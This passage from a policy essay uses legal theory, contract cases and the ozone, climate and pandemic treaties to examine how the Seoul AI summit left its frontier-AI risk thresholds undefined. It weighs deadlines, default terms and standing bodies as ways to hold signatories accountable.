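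Postponing a term makes an agreement less precise, but delegation can make up for this by letting a court or a technical body supply the missing meaning later. At Seoul, ministers postponed the shared thresholds in a voluntary text that gave no outsider the power to set them, so it scored low on precision, obligation and delegation.

### Why it can pay to wait

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. Lawmakers give a *rule* its content before anyone acts, as with a limit of 30 miles an hour. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge applies it to what a driver did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules are usually more expensive to create, because somebody has to do the research first. Standards are more expensive to use, because everyone who wants to obey or apply one has to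 work out what it means.

Suppose a rule costs £100,000 to write and £1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £10,000 to write and £10,000 per case. The standard is cheaper for up to nine cases, the two cost the same at ten, and the rule is cheaper after that. By this reasoning, a standard seems to suit frontier AI, because few companies build such models and the models change so quickly that a rule might be out of date before the tenth case.

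Kaplow also considers how people behave before a case reaches a judge. If they can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than to guess correctly how a judge will later interpret a standard. Compliance beforehand matters a great deal when the harm is irreversible. A court can award damages for a car crash and make other drivers more careful, but a judgment that a company should have withheld a model would come too late for anyone killed with its help.

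A postponed threshold is also not a standard in Kaplow's sense. The magistrate in the village without a speed limit couldn't reach a verdict, but he could have applied a standard such as "Drive at a reasonable speed."

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies similar reasoning to business contracts. The parties can put effort into drafting the contract or into litigating it later. If they agree on a widget that weighs ten pounds, a court only has to decide whose measurement to accept. If they agree on a widget of merchantable quality, the court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality, and weight may be only one of several measures. Scott and Triantis call these measures "proxies" and treat the choice between precise and vague terms as a choice about who picks the proxy and when.

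Vague contract terms can save money because the parties don't have to plan for everything that might happen. They pay to litigate what a term means only for the situation that does happen, and may avoid even that by settling. The court also has the benefit of hindsight. But the parties sometimes know more when they sign than a court could learn later, for instance about how much a late delivery would cost them. In that case they do better to write the figure into the contract.

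The choice should therefore depend partly on how much the best proxy will vary with future events. Scott and Triantis expect parties to be precise about proxies that should stay accurate whatever happens, and vague about those that depend on how things turn out. The best laboratory test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons depends on models that nobody has built yet, so there is good reason to leave it open. The companies at Seoul did so, but they also left open which office would receive their reports, although that doesn't depend on future models in the same way.

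Scott and Triantis trust business parties to find a good mix of precise and open terms because each side has its own lawyer and an interest in catching the other's evasions. They are less confident about legislatures, where many people must decide together and may not serve those they represent. The Seoul commitments are even further from their model, because each company wrote its own thresholds and had no counterparty to object that they were too easy to meet.

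### Provisional goals

Kaplow, Scott and Triantis mostly assume that somebody will have the necessary knowledge by the time a dispute arises. In *Fixing the Climate*, Sabel and Victor (2022) consider problems where nobody knows the answer and the only way to learn is to try. They recommend setting a bold goal while admitting that it may be wrong, having companies and regulators work towards it, and revising it every few years in light of what they learn. They call this "experimentalist governance", and their main example is the ozone agreements.

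Their goals can be revised but are still binding. Ditta describes a small-scale version of this at ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research. Its directors revise each project's goals with the researchers. The agency scrutinizes any project that keeps missing its goals, and ends it if changes cannot fix the problem.

The companies' safety frameworks partly resemble this approach, because the companies wrote them under uncertainty and have revised them as they learned. But in Sabel and Victor's model, a body that includes regulators and competing firms examines the evidence before anyone relaxes a target. Google DeepMind loosened its threshold for speeding up AI research without having to persuade anyone else that it had learned something.

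Experimentalism also assumes that the people involved want roughly the same thing. In a separate essay, Sabel and Victor write that only a thin consensus about goals is necessary. Jessica Green (2021), a political scientist, responded that the approach will achieve little until governments address the conflict between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy. Her objection also applies to AI, because better tests may settle whether a model can help somebody make a toxin, but the company that built the model will still have a financial reason to sell it.

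### How ambiguity excuses a breach

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally try to keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. It attributes apparent violations to other causes, including ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. Negotiators who can't resolve an issue often choose words that each side can interpret as it likes. As a result, nobody can say with confidence whether the treaty permits certain actions.

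Chayes and Chayes compare ambiguity to a defence in court. If other states accept ambiguity as an excuse, there was strictly speaking no violation. International tribunals can usually rule only on disputes between states that agree to use them, so a government acting in good faith can keep its own interpretation indefinitely.

Governments can also use ambiguity deliberately. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to place certain radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union then built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the Americans did not react. Later it built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet government to go further, though Chayes and Chayes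 report this as speculation. If the two governments had written "within 100 kilometres of the border", the Americans could have objected to the earlier radars straight away.

Even so, Chayes and Chayes don't recommend precision everywhere. Sometimes there isn't enough political agreement for more detail, and detail creates loopholes because people assume that whatever the drafters left out is allowed. NATO's members promised in very general words to maintain their capacity to resist armed attack, and that promise has lasted. Chayes and Chayes think a broad standard can work better than detailed regulations if there is "some confidence in those who are to apply the rules". NATO's members could rely on each other because they feared the same enemy. An AI developer lacks that confidence if it expects its rivals to read "as appropriate" as loosely as possible.

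Canfil's recent experiment suggests that the type of imprecision matters too. He distinguishes vague words, which have unclear boundaries, from general words, which cover a broad category. If a park bans "horse-drawn carriages", cars are still allowed. A ban on "vehicles" is general, so it covers cars even if nobody had imagined them when the rule was written. A ban on "large vehicles" is vague, because people could disagree about whether it covers a van.

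Canfil recruited 450 practising lawyers and advanced law students and asked them to advise on an imaginary treaty that limited the number of certain satellites. Some received a version with narrow technical definitions, and others received one with broader terms. The satellite either resembled earlier ones or had an unfamiliar kind of orbit. Under the narrow wording, participants tended to apply the limit to the familiar satellite but not the unfamiliar one. Under the broader wording, they tended to apply it to both. Working for a government that badly wanted to launch the satellite made no statistically significant difference to their conclusions.

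The broader version contained both general and vague clauses, so the experiment doesn't show how vague wording performs alone. The lawyers were also competing for prizes in a writing contest, and may have been more scrupulous than advisers whose employer has billions at stake. Canfil's historical evidence is more doubtful. He argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention failed to cover the nerve agent novichok because it was missing from a detailed list of chemicals, which member states needed more than two years to extend. The list did have that gap, but the convention also prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

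Canfil's distinction also applies to the two capabilities that ministers named at Seoul. Evading human oversight is a general category that already covers methods nobody has seen, so postponing a list of them would do little harm. But "meaningful" help with chemical or biological weapons is vague, so postponing its definition does more damage.

### Easy promises and hard bargains

Chayes and Chayes had defended the assumption that states usually comply with treaties, and other scholars had observed that they do so with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that a good record may only show that states choose easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the orchestras in her district. She finds no more wrong notes than in a district with full rehearsals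 and concludes that rehearsals waste money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their *depth*, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have done without the treaty. A country that was already going to cut its emissions by 10% can comply perfectly with a treaty requiring that cut. By the same measure, the duty to publish a framework required almost nothing of the companies that already had one when they signed at Seoul.

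Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the parties gain more by cheating. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes the other's cheating by abandoning the treaty for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's payoffs, but the pattern is more general because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

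An agreement without its main term usually requires little, so the parties may see no need for a penalty. If they later add a strict threshold, the agreement will require much more but have no penalty to support it. Governments that postpone both the threshold and the penalty will have to negotiate them together, when companies have the most to lose.

Not every postponed term needs a penalty. Downs and colleagues distinguish situations in which a party gains by cheating from *coordination games*, in which everyone gains from doing the same thing. Drivers, for example, need little persuading to keep to the same side of the road. Shared methods for testing models are fairly close to a coordination game, because institutes that use the same method can compare results. A threshold for withholding a model is very different, because a company may profit most when its rivals respect the threshold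 and it doesn't.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first agree on one of several possible deals and then stop each other from cheating on it. Political scientists had often argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat then has more future benefits to lose. Fearon accepts this for enforcement, but argues that a long future can make bargaining harder because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if the deal will last.

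Suppose two governments disagree about a threshold, and whichever gets its way gains 1 point a year. A government that holds out for a year loses 5 points. If the threshold will last for 20 years, a government can gain up to 20 points by holding out and may well refuse to compromise. If the threshold expires after two years, it can gain at most 2, so holding out isn't worthwhile. This is an argument for provisional terms that the parties must review soon, though short-lived terms also weaken enforcement because a party that cheats has less to lose.

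Fearon's argument also explains why parties so readily sign agreements that defer terms, since they can sign before they have bargained over those terms. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they will ever agree on them. If they later fail to produce a threshold, they may say that the science was not ready when in fact each was waiting for the other to concede.

### How courts treat unfinished bargains

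Judges face the same problem when two businesses sign a deal, leave a term to be settled later and then fall out. English courts refuse to enforce a bare "agreement to agree", but they will fill a gap if they have something independent of the parties' wishes to fill it with.

In *May and Butcher v The King* (1929), a company had arranged to buy the British government's surplus tents after the First World War, at prices to be agreed as the tents became available. The two sides couldn't agree on prices, and the House of Lords held that they had no contract because they had left a critical part of it undetermined.

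The buyers had two arguments that seemed good. The first was that English law already required a buyer to pay a reasonable price if the contract didn't fix one. But Viscount Dunedin pointed out that this rule applied when the parties were silent about the price, and these parties had promised to agree on it. If they had written nothing about the price, the court might have been able to apply the rule.

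The buyers also relied on a clause that sent disputes under the agreement to arbitration. The Lords replied that a failure to agree on the price was not a dispute under the agreement. The clause let the arbitrator interpret the bargain but not supply its missing terms. Naming a judge for the summit commitments would likewise achieve little if the judge could only apply thresholds and nobody had set them.

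Three years later the House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Hillas v Arcos*. Hillas, an English timber company, had bought Russian softwood from Arcos for the 1930 season, with an option to buy much more in 1931. The option didn't specify the mix of sizes and qualities. Arcos argued that it was too uncertain to enforce, and the Court of Appeal agreed, but the Lords enforced it. They could work out a fair mix from the earlier contract and the practice of the timber trade, and the parties had set the price at a discount to an official list.

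The wording in *Hillas* was not much more complete than in *May and Butcher*, but the Lords could fill in the missing terms because they had an outside standard and nothing in the deal prevented them from using it. Such standards take time to develop, and timber merchants had been trading for centuries. Frontier AI has almost no settled practice for a judge to consult, apart from some common elements in the companies' frameworks. The companies' practices may also be a poor guide, because what is usual in an industry isn't always safe.

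In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business agreed to keep negotiating with would-be buyers and to stop talking to anyone else, then sold it to somebody else. The House of Lords refused to enforce the agreement. Lord Ackner said that a duty to negotiate in good faith was unworkable, because each side is entitled to pursue its own interest and walk away, and a court could not tell whether it had a proper reason for doing so. He would have accepted a promise not to negotiate with others for a fixed period, which a judge can check much more easily than a party's motives, but this one had no time limit.

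American courts are sometimes more willing to judge how people negotiate. In *Teachers Insurance v Tribune* (1987), the newspaper company Tribune had accepted a lender's letter that set out the main terms of a $76 million loan and left the details for later. Interest rates then fell, which made the loan look expensive. Tribune refused to go ahead unless it could account for the loan in a particular way, although the letter did not include that condition.

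Judge Pierre Leval held that the letter bound both sides to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith within the framework they had agreed. The deal could still fall through if they honestly disagreed about the details. But neither side could abandon it or insist on a condition that contradicted it, and Leval found that Tribune had breached this duty.

Leval compared Tribune's behaviour with what it had already signed, so he didn't have to know what the finished loan agreement would have contained. This is the most promising of the four cases for leaving terms open, because it makes the process enforceable before the terms are agreed. If the ministers at Seoul had accepted a duty like Tribune's, they could have tried honestly and failed to agree without breaching it, but arriving in Paris without having tried would have been much harder to excuse.

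But even Leval relied on a detailed framework with a sum, an interest rate and two identifiable parties. The Seoul plan for shared thresholds had nothing comparable. If a deal for tents collapses, the buyer can sue or buy tents elsewhere, but the people a dangerous model might harm signed nothing at Seoul and have no alternative to turn to.

### A numerical illustration

Whether to settle a term now or later depends on what each choice is worth and how likely it is to succeed. The numbers here are invented.

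Suppose a threshold set today would be worth 60 points to public safety, but governments have only a 50% chance of agreeing to it. Its expected value is 0.5 × 60 = 30 points.

They could instead sign a *bare deferral*, which leaves the threshold to be set later and includes no fallback if it never is. This is easier to accept, so the chance of agreement rises to 90%. The threshold would also be better, worth 90 points, because people would know more by then. If the governments never settle it, the agreement is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that they do, the expected value is 0.9 × *p* × 90, or 81*p*. This exceeds 30 only if *p* is greater than 30/81, or about 37%.

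A third option is to add a default term, a rough threshold worth 30 points that applies automatically if the governments miss their deadline. Some governments will dislike it, so the chance of agreement falls to 70%. The expected value is 0.7 × (90*p* + 30 × (1 − *p*)), or 21 + 42*p*.

| Chance of filling the gap | Settle it now | Bare deferral | Deferral with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
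| 20% | 30 | 16.2 | 29.4 |
| 37% | 30 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| 60% | 30 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

If the chance of filling the gap is 20%, the default raises the value of deferring from 16.2 to 29.4, which is close to the value of settling the term now. If the chance is above about 54%, deferring without a default is best, because the default reduces the number of signatures and governments will rarely need it. A host who is confident that the next summit will finish the work could reasonably leave the default out, but hosts have strong incentives to be overconfident.

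The calculation assumes that an unfilled gap does no harm, which favors the bare deferral. If ministers tell the public that they have agreed on thresholds when they haven't, pressure for real ones may fade. Suppose this false comfort does 10 points of harm. At a 20% chance of filling the gap, the value of the bare deferral falls from 16.2 to 9, and the chance must exceed about 43% for deferring to beat settling the term now.

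The calculation also undervalues the default a little, because it assumes that the default doesn't affect the chance that the parties fill the gap. A default they dislike gives them a reason to come back and negotiate. If it raised that chance from 20% to 40%, the value of the third option would rise from 29.4 to 37.8.

### What makes a good default term?

The reasonable price in English sales law is a mild default. It gives the parties roughly what they would probably have agreed on, so neither has much reason to avoid it. A *penalty default* is deliberately worse for the parties than a deal they could reach themselves. In an interview also called *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), Sabel compares it to a judge who tells a divorcing couple that if they can't divide their property, the court will do it for them, in a way that suits neither of them. The couple then have a reason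 to tell each other what they own and what they need.

A penalty default is particularly useful when companies know more than regulators. Sabel's main example is California's programme to reduce pollution from cars. The regulator didn't know how clean an engine could be, and the manufacturers had no reason to help it find out. As long as they all kept quiet, none of them had to take a risk on new technology. The regulator threatened to impose demanding standards over several years, but offered to tighten or relax them as evidence came in. Each manufacturer then had to worry that a rival would talk first and get standards that suited its own engines.

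AI companies have a similar advantage over governments, since they know far more about their unreleased models. A government could announce that, from a certain date, no developer may release a model above some crude limit on computing power unless it passes an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. The limit would catch some harmless models, so companies would have good reason to explain what a better test looks like.

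The parties have to believe that the default will apply. The EU's original start date for high-risk systems was not a credible default, since legislators moved it before it arrived. A default can also be badly chosen. If the strictest threshold in any company's framework had automatically applied to all the Seoul signatories, a company far behind the frontier could have held back its competitors by writing an extremely strict threshold that barely constrained its own work.

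Barbera also asked whether penalty defaults work only if a company loses a lot by leaving. Sabel's answer was "both yes and no". A palm oil producer shut out of Europe and North America can still sell in poorer, less regulated markets, but these are growing slowly and pay badly, so an ambitious producer will want to meet the stricter rules. A company that drops a voluntary commitment, by contrast, can keep selling to the same customers. It might lose some of their trust, but it would lose access to the market only if a government made the default a condition of selling there.

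## Have agreements that postponed their terms worked in other fields?

Of three well-known cases, one worked very well, one has had mixed results, and one is unfinished. In 1985 governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without limiting any chemicals. They added limits two and a half years later and have since phased out almost all the chemicals responsible. Governments have been filling in missing terms on climate change since 1992, while global emissions have kept rising. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 can't take effect until countries agree on an annex, and they have already missed the deadline for it.

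### Ozone: no limits at first, then a near-total ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam furniture. In 1974 two chemists discovered that CFCs could break down the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012).

The governments that met in Vienna in March 1985 promised only "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment. Under UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), they would control activities "should it be found" that these were damaging the ozone layer or were likely to. Some governments had hoped for more, and a working group had been drafting a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to control CFCs, but hadn't finished it.

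They did settle how the work would continue. In a resolution reproduced by the Dutch legal database Overheid.nl, they asked the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to convene a new working group, and authorised him to call a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". They also asked for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and urged every state to limit its CFC emissions in the meantime. All of this could start before the convention came into force in 1988.

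The resolution was not binding, and its "if possible" is about as noncommittal as the ministers' wording at Seoul. But it put a named official in charge of producing a draft, which the ministers did not do.

Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the signatories described their numerical limits as precautionary.

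The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of 1.0 in 1986, and 5,000 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.6, for a total of 13,000 weighted tonnes. Its annual limit would be 13,000 weighted tonnes from July 1989, 10,400 (80%) from July 1993, and 6,500 (50%) from July 1998. The country could choose which of the two to cut, and anyone with its production and trade figures could check its total.

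The last of those cuts would apply by default unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted against it. A government that disliked the cut therefore had to assemble a large majority to stop it.

Several other clauses made the protocol hard to ignore or outgrow:

- Expert panels would assess the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990.
- On the basis of those assessments, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could tighten the limits. The decision would bind the countries that had voted against it.
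- Each country had to report its production, imports and exports every year.
- Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside it.
- Developing countries that used little could delay each step by ten years.

Even in the Montreal Protocol, governments left the procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules to their first meeting. They adopted an interim procedure only in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. By then the limits were clear and data were coming in, so a committee could judge whether countries were complying. The committee mostly helps countries that are struggling to comply draw up a plan with dates. UNEP put compliance at over 99% in 2012.

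The first limits, set in 1987, were far too weak, and they mattered less than the means of correcting them. NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports in *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* that full compliance would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of the most damaging chemicals in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for CFCs forward to 1996. Projections showed a long-term decline in chlorine and bromine only with the 1992 changes.

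UNEP reports that yearly production of ozone-depleting substances fell from more than 1.8 million weighted tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010. Consumption fell by 99% between 1986 and 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Consumption of ozone-depleting substances in EU and worldwide*. Emissions have fallen more slowly, by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022, partly because old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak. If countries keep complying, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but NOAA (2026) attributes this to the weather and says the long-term recovery is on track.

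It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the treaty. NOAA's scenario of a world without it assumes that emissions would have grown by 3% a year, which is probably too high. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned many CFC sprays in the late 1970s, and one manufacturer, SC Johnson, had given them up in 1975. But CFCs were easier to replace in aerosols than in refrigeration and circuit-board cleaning, which needed new chemicals or methods. UNEP credits industry with repeatedly producing alternatives as the requirements became stricter. That supports Sabel and Victor's view that the ozone agreements helped to create the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

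Money helped too. Since 1990 a fund has paid for developing countries to switch, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years. At the same meeting they failed to agree on new monitoring stations and postponed a decision on strengthening the treaty's institutions to their 2027 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Climate: decades of filling in terms

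In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not say how much warming was dangerous. The Seoul Ministerial Statement left "severe" undefined in roughly the same way. Governments did not adopt 2°C as the limit on warming until 2010, 18 years after the convention.

Developed countries also accepted a loosely worded aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention required its first conference to review whether this was enough. At that conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided that it wasn't and set a deadline of 1997 to negotiate something stronger.

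Negotiators met the deadline with the Kyoto Protocol. Developed countries accepted emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no targets. The negotiators left the rules for trading emissions, counting forests toward the targets and dealing with violations for later, and settled most of them in Marrakesh in 2001. By then the United States, the largest emitter at the time, had rejected the protocol. It took effect without the Americans in 2005.

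The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was strict on paper. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, so a country that was 100 million tonnes over would have to make up 130 million. Canada was heading well past its limit and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Parties cannot easily punish a country that can withdraw before the penalty applies.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, by Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with credits from elsewhere. As a group, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target. But about 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", spare allowances held mostly by former communist countries whose industries had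 collapsed in the early 1990s, before the targets were negotiated. Downs and colleagues warned that countries can comply fully with a treaty because its promises are easy to keep.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped negotiating each other's climate targets and let each country set its own, much as each AI company sets its own thresholds. Each country must submit a new target every five years. The countries agreed on common rules for reporting progress but left most of the details to a rulebook due in 2018.

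Governments finished most of the Paris rulebook on time, in Katowice, but the rules for carbon markets took much longer. Suppose Ghana cuts its emissions by a million tonnes and sells the credit to Switzerland. If both countries count the cut towards their targets, the records show a cut of two million tonnes instead of one. Governments disagreed about how to prevent this and about whether old credits from the Kyoto period should still count. Talks failed in 2018 and 2019. A conference in Glasgow settled the main rules in 2021, and one in Baku settled the remaining details in 2024, nine years after the Paris Agreement.

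The delay in agreeing on rules for carbon markets did limited damage because the rest of the Paris Agreement had been in force since 2016 and could work without those markets. It also left the countries that wanted the rules with little leverage over those that were blocking them.

There is little evidence that reporting and review change what governments do. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) used survey experiments on Americans to test one step in the process. Foreign criticism increased respondents' support for keeping the Paris commitments. The effect was strongest when the government had done part of what it promised, and it shrank when the government defended itself. However, greater public support does not necessarily lead to lower emissions.

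The Paris Agreement's deadlines have little force. New national targets were due in February 2025, and only 13 of 195 parties submitted theirs on time. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, for the second time. UN projections of warming this century have still fallen, from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement to about 2.8°C under the policies in place ten years later. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered the projections anyway, and nobody can say with confidence how much the agreement contributed to the fall.

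### Pandemics: an agreement that is waiting for its annex

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it doesn't bind any country yet. Countries left the most contentious subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to an annex, and they cannot start ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex.

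When a dangerous virus appears, laboratories elsewhere need samples and genetic sequences quickly. Countries that supply them want a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs, which many poorer countries did not get in time during COVID-19. Under the main agreement, manufacturers that take part should make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex still has to establish who must sign up to this exchange, what they get in return, and how it will be enforced.

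A working group was due to deliver the annex to the May 2026 assembly (WHO, 2025). In March the group extended its talks to the end of April, and on 1 May it agreed that it needed more time. The assembly then gave it another year, with the option of finishing sooner at a special session. After the latest round of talks ended in mid-November, countries said they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

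The main dispute is about what companies must sign before they get access to samples and data. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026), published by Health Policy Watch, reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised contracts. African countries want samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that collected them. A manufacturer would have to accept terms for using the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful, timely and traceable access to it, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

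*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that basic definitions were also still open in September, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan's organisation, the Third World Network, supports developing countries in the talks. Some delegations told it that there was no reason to rush, given what was at stake. Others see more danger in the delay. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

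Both attitudes make sense given the agreement's structure. Governments that care most about sharing vaccines insisted on tying the annex to everything else, so that wealthy countries could not take only the parts they liked. This gives them leverage that the advocates of carbon-market rules never had. But it also means that the agreement's other duties, such as preventing outbreaks and strengthening supply chains, have to wait for the annex. Until then, countries rely on an older set of binding rules, the International Health Regulations, which they strengthened in 2024. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, so the annex may not cover some of the companies that matter most.

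Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told negotiators in November that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that works and that they can strengthen later. The ozone negotiators started with such a system and strengthened it, but they could tighten a weak limit by majority vote. A poor country that accepts a weak annex has no assurance that a majority could strengthen it later.

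A two-year delay would not be unusual. The CFC protocol took slightly longer, even though its negotiators had started work on it before they met in Vienna.

### The three cases and the AI summits

| | Ozone | Climate | Pandemics | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to settle the main postponed term | 2½ years | 5½ years to the first binding targets; 9 years for carbon markets after Paris | Two years, if countries finish in May 2027 | No shared threshold 2½ years after Seoul |
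| Standing body | UNEP, then a permanent secretariat | A UN secretariat | The WHO | None |
| Date | "If possible in 1987" | 1997 for targets; 2018 for the Paris rules | May 2026, now May 2027 | The Paris summit, with no new date since |
| Duty to continue | A treaty duty to cooperate on new rules, plus a resolution | A treaty duty to review the first aims | An instruction from the World Health Assembly | None |
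| Measurable quantities | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Tonnes of emissions, though forests are hard to count | Doses, but not the value of a sample | Computing power, but not risk |
| Substitutes | Some in 1987, and more as limits tightened | Few in 1992, many now | None for samples; sequences may be available elsewhere | Safeguards or less capable models, neither of them a full replacement |
| Few producers able to bear the cost | Yes | No | Yes, for vaccines | Yes |

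The AI summits had a deadline, a small group of rich producers and one rough but usable measure, computing power. They had no standing body and no obligation to continue negotiating, so when the deadline passed, nobody had to produce a draft. As much time has now passed since the Seoul summit as passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

In the other three cases, someone was always required to return to the unfinished terms. Climate negotiators twice failed to agree on carbon markets, and each time the subject was on the agenda again at their next conference. The pandemic working group has missed its deadline but is still under instruction to finish. Having staff, a set date and a duty to continue seems to help negotiators get terms written.

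They don't guarantee that the terms will be enough. Climate negotiators had all three, and emissions still rose. Ozone was an easier problem for reasons that didn't come from diplomacy. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and many could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels were used throughout the economy, and for a long time no alternative could replace them at a similar price.

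AI resembles ozone in that there are few producers, and climate in that those producers would have to give up a lot. A chemical company that stopped making CFCs could sell its customers another coolant, and its competitors faced the same limits. An AI developer that holds back its best model can sell only an older one, possibly while a competitor holds back nothing. Safeguards that made a dangerous model safe to release would be the equivalent of the new coolant. Some companies already rely on safeguards to release models, but nobody can yet show that they are sufficient for the most capable ones.

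Three selected cases can't establish a general rule. Ozone and climate differ in their measurements, substitutes and producers, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The ozone agreement is also well known because it succeeded, while framework agreements that failed get less attention. And governments may give a secretariat and a firm date to problems they already intend to solve, so these features may not be what made the agreements work.

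### What larger studies have found

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of the effects of treaties in general and statistically analysed the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters wanted, but treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Among the features that drafters can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed signs of improving the results.

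The study did not separate treaties that postponed their terms from those that set them at the start, so it can't show whether postponement does harm. But it gives reason to doubt that agreeing on a threshold would have changed much without a way to enforce it. The ozone agreement, which banned trade with countries that hadn't joined, is closer to the kind of treaty that works.

Leaders have done more to keep their summit promises than cynics might expect, though the figures should be read with care. *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) examined the economic promises that leaders of the largest Western economies made at their yearly summits, and found that they achieved about a third of what they had promised on average. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which follows the meetings of 20 major economies, reports average compliance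 of around 70% since 2008.

Much of that gap may come from the scoring. The Toronto group gives a government +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial or unfinished work and −1 for failing, then converts the average to a percentage. A government that half-finished everything would average 0, which converts to 50%. The group also gives more weight to actions than to results, while von Furstenberg and Daniels compared the promises with what happened in the economy.

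Both sets of researchers also had to choose promises specific enough to score. The companies' pledge at Seoul to publish a framework by the next summit would easily qualify, but the ministers' "ambition of developing proposals" probably would not. These compliance rates therefore likely leave out many of the promises whose terms governments postponed.

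## What would a postponed term need in order to keep signatories accountable?

A postponed term would need someone responsible for writing it, a fixed deadline, and a public answer from each signatory when the deadline arrives. The ministers at Seoul could have agreed to all three without setting any thresholds. A default term and outside reviews would hold signatories to their word more effectively, but they would require more of governments and companies, some of which would probably have refused to sign.

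### What two research groups asked for before Paris

Before the Paris summit, two groups published proposals with several of these features. Dennis and colleagues at GovAI wanted to make the summit series last. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted governments to take the first steps towards international thresholds.

Dennis and colleagues hoped the summits would become the main place for tracking safety commitments. Companies would report on their frameworks at each meeting, and the AI safety institutes would present their latest research. GovAI and the UK's institute had already held a trial run in November 2024, a conference where companies gave detailed updates. To keep the reports coming, they suggested choosing hosts two summits ahead and pairing a country that has leading AI companies with one that doesn't. This would cost little money, but each host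 would lose some control over its agenda.

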